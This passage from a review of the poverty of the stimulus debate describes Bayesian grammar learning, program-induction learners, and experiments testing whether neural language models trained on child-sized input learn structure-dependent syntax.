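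The main analysis counts each pattern once, however often adults used it. When Perfors and colleagues instead counted all 21,671 tokens, the best regular grammar scored much higher than the best context-free grammar (−135,704 against −145,729). There are almost ten times as many tokens as types but no more variety, so fit matters much more relative to simplicity. This favors the regular grammars, because the context-free grammars allow more sentences that nobody said and so fit less closely.

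Linguists usually judge a grammar by which sentences it allows, regardless of how often they occur. But people clearly notice how often things happen, so a learner needs a reason to ignore frequency when judging a grammar. Perfors and colleagues suggest that speakers produce some sentences from the grammar and repeat others from memory. Someone who says "How's it going?" for the thousandth time probably isn't building it from rules, so the repetition provides no new evidence about the rules.

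They built this idea into a larger model, in which the learner also estimates which sentences came from the grammar. If a pattern occurs six times, the learner might conclude that the grammar produced it once and the other five came from memory, or that the grammar produced all six. Under this model, the best context-free grammar again scored higher than the best regular one, at −133,659 compared with −133,958.

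There are far too many ways of dividing the sentences between grammar and memory to check them all, so these figures come from eight approximate searches of 1,000 steps each. The searches accepted 35% of the proposed steps toward counting types and only 9% of those toward counting tokens, which supports the idea that types are the better evidence. But Perfors and colleagues left out the most detailed regular grammar, which was the obvious one to include because it had scored best on tokens. It would probably have lost, because it was more than 2,000 behind on types and the searches kept moving toward types.

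The weakest part of the case against innateness is that the learner must be disposed to discount repetition, even though it needs no bias toward phrases. If that disposition were specific to language, nativists could claim it as innate linguistic knowledge. Perfors and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether it is, though they think it could come from general features of memory. They predict that people who learn artificial grammars in the laboratory will also rely on which types of sentence occur, not how often each occurs.

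### The reply from Chomsky and colleagues

In *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011), Berwick, Pietroski, Chomsky and colleagues welcome the evidence that regular grammars describe English badly, but deny that it answers the original argument, which concerned how rules work. A grammar could divide "The boy who is smiling is happy" into the right phrases and still contain the rule "front the first auxiliary". A child could therefore discover that sentences have phrases without discovering that rules must refer to them.

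Perfors and colleagues wrote that once a learner has phrases, any reasonable method of learning rules over them should produce rules that depend on structure. Berwick and colleagues object that a general-purpose learner has no grounds for finding the linear rule unreasonable, and that excluding it means assuming a constraint on grammars, presumably one specific to language.

They also want an explanation of meaning. "Can eagles that fly eat?" means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" It can't mean "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", although that is a sensible question. English speakers keep to this pattern even when it leads to nonsense. "Was the hiker who fed the granola fed the parking meters?" has only the bizarre reading in which someone fed parking meters to the hiker, although a hiker who was fed granola could have put coins in the meters. The model works with strings of word classes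 and doesn't explain which meanings a string can have.

Berwick and colleagues propose a different test, in which a Bayesian learner would choose among four kinds of grammar. Each grammar would be either regular or context-free, with added rules relating statements to questions that either depend on structure or don't. They regard the outcome as open, since such rules can make a grammar much shorter but can also make it allow far too many sentences.

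Perfors and colleagues knew an earlier version of these objections, which Berwick and Chomsky had presented in 2008. They answer that they are asking a narrower question, how a learner could come to represent sentences with phrases at all. They think this problem is more basic because structure-dependent rules must refer to phrases. They also doubt that speakers turn statements into questions by moving words. Their grammars build questions directly, so there is no movement rule for the learner to discover.

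Berwick and colleagues are right about the original argument. No grammar in the study contains a rule that fronts the first auxiliary of a statement, because none of the available formats can express one. This restriction is close to Chomsky's own proposal that the mental notation for grammar cannot express "leftmost". The 2006 paper went too far in concluding that structure dependence need not be innate, since the learner had no chance to choose a rule that ignored structure. The 2011 claim about phrases survives the objection. It matters because nativists had also held that a child couldn't infer phrase structure without a bias specific to language.

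### What the learner starts with

Besides the ability to represent phrases, the learner starts out knowing the class of every word. Some evidence suggests that children know something about word classes before age two, and that these classes can be learned from the contexts in which words appear. But the best regular grammar might look quite different with other classes, so Perfors and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with classes that a program has learned.

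The learner is also idealized. The researchers could not search every possible grammar, and they concede that children may need innate biases to guide the search. They argue only that children need not have an innate bias toward phrase structure.

If children learn that language has phrase structure, it is odd that all known languages seem to have it. Perfors and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Children might have a linguistic bias toward phrase structure, even if they could learn it without one. Human thought might also have nested structure, which children would expect to find in the sentences that express it. Or there might be no bias, in which case some languages could lack phrase structure, as the linguist Daniel Everett and others have claimed.

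### Learners that write their own grammars

*One model for the learning of language* (Yang and Piantadosi, 2022) describes a later model in which the learner writes small computer programs that generate strings, rather than choosing from a short list of grammar types. It builds the programs from a few simple operations, such as joining two strings, taking the first character, flipping a coin and letting a program call itself. Shorter programs have higher priors, and Bayes' rule combines this preference with how well each program fits the data, as before. A draft with the same title (Yang, 2017) presents this as an improvement on the grammar study, which built in a handful of alternatives and so drew the criticism that it assumed more than universal grammar does.

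One test used the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, in which every a has a matching b, much as every "if" has a "then". No regular grammar can generate exactly this set. The learner found a program that writes an a and a b and flips a coin to decide whether to run itself again between them. Running the program produces nested units like [a [a b] b], so the learner in effect discovered a phrase structure rule. In the 2017 version, five to ten examples were often enough for simple patterns like this.

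Yang and Piantadosi first tested the learner on 56 such artificial languages. It learned regular and context-free patterns, and some that no context-free grammar can generate, though it learned a few languages only approximately. One of its operations inserts a string into the middle of another, which makes nested patterns shorter to write and so gives them a slight advantage. But the 2017 version learned several nested patterns without that operation.

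Critics have raised much the same objection as Berwick and colleagues. Murphy and Leivada wrote that the model learns "strings, not structures". Piantadosi and Yang answer in *Reply to Murphy and Leivada* (2022) that a learner can get an unlimited set of strings right only by finding the process that generates them. Kodner, Caplan and Charles Yang pointed out that a model based on short word sequences can also score well on these tests. Piantadosi and Yang respond in *Reply to Kodner et al* (2022) that this holds only for regular languages, and show such a model failing on others.

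These replies show that the learner finds some structure, but not that it finds the structure people use, because the tests score only the strings and different programs can generate the same strings.

Tenenbaum has also worked on program learning, in *Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction* (Ellis, Albright and colleagues, 2022). Program learning reduces what the modeller has to write in advance, but so far Yang and Piantadosi have tested it mainly on artificial strings, not on recordings like Adam's. They report a perfect F-score on a small fragment of English after a few hundred sentences, but acknowledge that the model has difficulty with English auxiliaries, the subject of Chomsky's original example.

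## What language models learn from text, and what this shows about innate knowledge

A language model is a neural network that learns by predicting the next word of a text. Nobody writes grammatical rules into it, yet current models handle complex English questions well. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), Yang, Bisazza and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 pairs of sentences such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and "Did the man who read the table will leave?" The pairs covered nine constructions used in poverty of the stimulus arguments. For each construction, the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in more than 90% of pairs.

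GPT-5.4 is good evidence that, at least for these constructions, text contains enough information for a learner to work out syntax and a network without a built-in grammar can use it, though its training text may also have included linguists' discussions of them. This doesn't settle whether a child's far smaller input would be enough, which is the question behind the poverty of the stimulus argument.

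A child has heard between 6 million and 60 million words by age five, according to the three studies that Yang and colleagues compare. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on 40 gigabytes of text, or very roughly seven billion words. Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a hundred thousand times the highest estimate for a child.

### Networks that get a child's share of words

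Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained two kinds of network on about 8.5 million words that North American adults had spoken to children. On the estimate they use, American children hear 10 to 33 million words by age three, so the training text was slightly below the low end of that range. One kind of network, an LSTM, reads a sentence one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. The other, a transformer, is the design behind current language models and can refer back directly to any earlier word. Both predicted ordinary speech to children better than a standard statistical model of five-word sequences.

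The test started from statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try." Yedetore and colleagues made six questions from each one by putting either the first or the main auxiliary at the front and deleting the first, the main one or neither from its original place. The correct question is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" The networks most often gave the highest probability to questions like "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", and they chose the correct type second least often. Even if questions with the doubled auxiliary that children often produce also count as following the phrase-based rule, LSTMs followed that rule 26% of the time and transformers 27%, compared with 33% for random choice.

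This is a harder test than Reali and Christiansen's choice between two questions, because avoiding one odd pair of words is not enough to pick the right option out of six.

In a second experiment, the networks learned to turn statements into questions from 10,870 real examples. They almost always began ordinary questions with the right word. When the first auxiliary was not the main one, they followed the linear rule more often than the phrase-based one. Their choices also depended on the particular auxiliaries, and with some pairs they put the same word first wherever it had stood in the statement. Training on the whole body of speech beforehand should have supplied the indirect evidence that Perfors and colleagues had in mind, but it helped the LSTMs only a little and made the transformers worse.

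Given similar speech, the learner in the 2011 grammar study came to favor grammars with phrase structure, so the speech may contain evidence for phrase structure that these networks fail to use. But the learner compared largely ready-made grammars, and its input contained only word classes, so it could not form a rule about "can" in particular.

Yedetore and colleagues lean toward a more nativist reading. Their results rule out the idea that any learner who predicts speech well will also generalize as children do. Either some other general-purpose learner might succeed, or only a learner with a bias toward hierarchical structure can. They think the second is more likely, because LSTMs and transformers are the best general learners of text available and so should have found clear evidence of hierarchical structure if there was any. The argument is reasonable but not strong, since the best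 predictor of the next word isn't necessarily the best at finding a compact grammar. Yedetore and colleagues also point out that the networks had no access to meaning, intonation or the visible world.

Yang and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 10, 30 and 50 million words. About three quarters of the text was transcribed speech, including film subtitles, and the rest was mostly simple stories and encyclopedia articles. For one set of networks, they removed every sentence that would directly decide between the right and wrong rules. Besides questions, they tested three other things:

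- Islands are phrases that a question word cannot be moved out of, which is why "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is wrong.
- Binding determines which noun a word like "herself" can refer to.
- "Want to" can become "wanna" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

After only 10 million words, transformers did better than chance on all four tests, where guessing gives 50%. They scored 78% on "wanna", 68% on islands, 56% on questions and 53% on binding. At 50 million words, the binding score rose to 65%, but the score on questions did not improve.

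| Training text | Transformer, questions | Five-word model, questions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | 55.7% | 60.7% |
| 30 million words | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| 50 million words | 53.8% | 56.9% |
| GPT-2's 40 gigabytes | 78.7% | not tested |

Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn these constructions from surprisingly little text, which challenges the claim that innate syntax is the only possible route. That seems fair for islands but not for Chomsky's own example, because a model that uses only the previous four words, and cannot represent a main clause, did slightly better on it than the transformers.

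Restoring the decisive questions to the training text at their natural rate, about 0.2% of sentences, barely changed the transformers' scores on questions. The disputed frequency of such sentences therefore hardly matters, at least for learners of this kind.

Children's scores are hard to compare with the networks'. In Crain and Nakayama's experiment, the younger children got 38% of questions right and the older ones 80%. But the children had to produce a whole question, which nobody could do 38% of the time by guessing, while the networks only had to rank two questions. The trends differ more clearly, since children improve greatly between the ages of three and six, while the networks' scores on questions stayed flat as their input grew from 10 million words to 50 million.

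### When a network comes to favor phrases

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found conditions in which small transformers do prefer the phrase-based rule. They trained the networks on an artificial fragment of English. The training questions were made from statements like "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", in which the first auxiliary is also the main one, so both rules fit. Statements like "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" appeared only as sentences to copy. The researchers then tested whether the networks would begin the question for such a statement with "does" or "doesn't".

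The result depended on what the network was trained to predict. Of five training objectives, only language modeling, which means predicting every word of both the statement and the question, led to phrase-based generalization on all the tasks. On English questions, these networks averaged about 75%, and some of the five runs were perfect. Networks trained only to produce the question from the statement mostly failed. Earlier experiments, including well-known ones by Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen, had trained networks in this second way. Their results had suggested that networks without built-in tree structure would not generalize by phrases, but that conclusion no longer holds in general.

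To explain why predicting every word makes a difference, Ahuja and colleagues suggest that it rewards a good account of whole sentences, and that the simplest such account may be a grammar with phrases. They tested this with the scoring method from the 2011 study. The task was to choose the verb in sentences like "My zebra by the yaks swims". A phrase-based rule makes the verb agree with "zebra", while a linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks". They wrote grammars for both rules and trained transformers only on sentences that fit both.

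When the training sentences came from 120 sentence types, the context-free grammar scored −1,006 and the regular grammar −1,235, where closer to zero is again better. The regular grammar fit the data slightly better, by 23, but was much more complex. A transformer trained on these sentences chose the phrase-based verb nearly every time. When there were only 12 types, the one-state grammar had the best score, at −172, and the context-free grammar scored −203. The transformer then chose the phrase-based verb about half the time, showing no preference. Both training sets had 50,000 sentences, so the difference came from the variety of sentences rather than their number.

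The striking match with the Bayesian learner rests on only two data sets. The context-free grammar beat the regular one in both, so the theory predicts the second result only if the one-state grammar counts as a competitor. Ahuja and colleagues describe the finding as a correlation and do not claim that the transformer contains a grammar.

Another of their experiments suggests that a transformer works quite differently from the 2011 learner. They took a partly trained network that got 30% of the test questions right and found that switching off one set of components left a smaller network that always followed the phrase-based rule, while switching off a different set left one that always followed the linear rule. They could still find both smaller networks late in training, when the full network mostly followed the phrase-based rule. Adding 10,000 decisive examples to the training data prevented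 the linear one from forming. So a transformer can hold two incompatible generalizations at once, with one gradually coming to dominate.

Yedetore and colleagues also trained networks to predict every word, but their networks did not come to prefer rules based on phrase structure. The most likely explanation is the difference in data. Ahuja and colleagues' artificial sentences are full of relative clauses, while the sentences in Yedetore's collection average five words. A transformer may need more speech than parents provide to detect phrase structure, even if that amount is enough for an ideal learner.

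### Giving a network a Bayesian learner's biases

If networks need a stronger bias to learn from a child's input, that bias need not be specific to language. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to give a network a fairly general bias. They began with a prior modeled on Yang and Piantadosi's program learner, which favors languages with short descriptions. That learner needs up to seven days to learn a single artificial language, so it is too slow to run on millions of words of English. A network can handle that much text, but it normally starts with random connection strengths and learns slowly.

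Their method, which they published in *Nature Communications*, chooses better starting strengths:

1. Draw an artificial language at random from the Bayesian learner's prior.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on a few strings from that language.
3. Test the copy on other strings from the language.
4. Adjust the original network so that the next copy would have learned the language better.

After 25,000 rounds, the network learned Yang and Piantadosi's 56 test languages from about as few examples as the Bayesian learner did. The same network with a random start needed about ten times as many. McCoy and Griffiths also prepared a network on languages that don't involve recursion (the repetition of a unit without limit). That network did worse on test languages that require recursion, which suggests that the procedure transfers the intended bias.

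The benefit for English was small. After training on 8.6 million words of speech to children, the prepared network had a perplexity of 19.66, against 19.75 for the network with a random start. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a model just as uncertain. The prepared network also did better on long chains of phrases, as in "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue", but on most other grammatical tests the differences were slight or inconsistent.

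In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well and colleagues (2026) doubt that the network acquired a Bayesian prior at all. They point out that a prior continues to influence a learner for as long as it learns, while starting connection strengths only determine where it begins. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it increasingly memorized its examples and got worse at predicting new strings.

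They also object to the scoring, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. One of the languages consists of the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. After 1,000 examples, the longest with 16 of each letter, the network had a perfect score, but it could not correctly predict where a string would end once there were more than 38 of each letter. The Bayesian learner had found the rule and would be right at any length.

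Goodale et al. (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, explain the improvement differently. They found that preparing a network on one well-chosen artificial language could help as much as preparing it on 5,000. This suggests that the network learns useful mechanisms, such as a way of counting, rather than a preference among languages.

These criticisms are convincing about the prior, but a network's starting strengths still affect how much data it needs. The tenfold saving, however, comes from the lenient scoring. Even this more modest result is interesting for the dispute about innateness, because it shows that a learner can begin with a helpful bias that nobody could read off as a list of rules, and that the bias can come from something other than human language. McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that children acquire their biases this way. They propose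 using the method to give different networks different biases and see which ones learn most like children.

Yang and colleagues did something similar with 10 million words. They first trained one network on strings of matching brackets, which Hu, Petty and colleagues had found in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* helps networks learn natural language. Another network gave extra weight to recent words early in training, to imitate a young child's limited memory. A third learned to direct its attention according to the grammatical structure of each sentence, which a separate program supplied. The third did best on questions and binding, while combining the first two methods helped with islands. None of them consistently closed the gap with children. The third network's success is weak support for nativism, because the network received an analysis of every training sentence, which is much more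 help than an innate expectation that sentences are built from phrases would be.

### What linguists conclude

Steven Piantadosi, who co-designed the program learner, argued in 2023 that language models refute nativist theories of language because the models succeed with a "relatively unconstrained" architecture. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) replies that people learn to talk without reading nearly as much text. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) attributes the models' success to a rich stimulus, whereas humans learn language despite a poor one.

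That reply works against arguments from systems like GPT-5.4, but it has less force against the networks that learned about islands from 10 million words. Piantadosi's premise also needs qualifying. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) draws on work by Marco Baroni and others to argue that a network's mathematical structure makes some generalizations easier than others. A network's success would therefore show that the inductive biases a learner needs don't have to be grammatical, not that a learner can do without them.

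In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a response to 25 commentaries on an earlier article of theirs, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue that language models don't replace linguistic theories but are useful for studying how a system very unlike a grammar can learn grammatical structure. They mainly argue that training a system on strings of words doesn't limit it to representing strings of words. They note that children hear a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that children can represent only sound. Researchers have also found representations of hierarchical structure inside models, and have altered them to see how the output changes. Futrell and Mahowald cite Ahuja and colleagues' experiment as an example of learning from indirect evidence in the sense of the 2011 study. They accept that models sometimes analyze sentences wrongly and don't always generalize as people do.

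Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir used such errors in a 2024 article to defend the poverty of the stimulus. They looked at exceptions to the rules about islands, which are phrases that normally block a question word from standing for something inside them. "Which report did you file reading?" is not English, but "Which report did you file without reading?" is fine, even though "which report" is also the object of "reading", inside an island. A similar exception allows "Which film did Ann love and Ben hate?" Yang and colleagues' summary of the article says that models that had learned the basic restrictions were not sensitive to these exceptions. Lan, Chemla and Katzir argue that if a general learner with more text than any child still gets the exceptions wrong, text alone is not enough to learn them, and speakers must also rely on something innate.

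The argument is sound only if the network makes good use of its text. Ahuja and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it does, since changing only the training objective turned failure into success on the same data. Models have also become much better at syntax, as GPT-5.4's improvement over GPT-2 on questions shows. GPT-5.4's high scores aren't a direct answer to Lan, Chemla and Katzir, though, because Yang and colleagues tested the restrictions and not the exceptions. If a newer model handles the exceptions after training on trillions of words, nativists can reasonably reply that no child encounters that many.

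### Tenenbaum on language, thought and what children start with

Tenenbaum was not involved in any of these network experiments, and it was Ahuja and colleagues who inferred that transformers favor phrases for the same reason his Bayesian learner does. His writing about neural networks has focused more on what comes before language and what lies beyond it.

In *Building machines that learn and think like people* (2017), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman argued that machines would need something like the "start-up software" of human infants. They emphasized two parts, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. Intuitive physics includes expecting that objects continue to exist when out of sight, move along connected paths and don't pass through one another. Intuitive psychology includes expecting that other people have goals and act efficiently to reach them. Infants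 show signs of both in their first year, well before they can form questions.

They argued that this equipment is available early enough to support later learning, but did not insist that it is innate rather than acquired from experience. This fits the minimal nativism of the causality paper. They gave language a smaller role because they thought it builds on these earlier abilities.

Tenenbaum returned to the subject in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024), written with Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova, Evelina Fedorenko and others. They separate formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language to do things in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. They make this distinction partly because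 reasoning depends largely on different brain areas from language, and some people who have lost most of their language after a stroke can still solve logical and mathematical problems.

They judged that language models had become very good at the formal part, at least in English, but that their functional competence was patchy. The judgment about functional competence describes the models of 2023 and is now out of date, but the distinction between formal and functional competence doesn't depend on it. If grammar and thought are separate abilities, a network that learns grammar from text is evidence about how much innate grammar a learner needs, but little evidence about whether infants need a head start in understanding objects and people.
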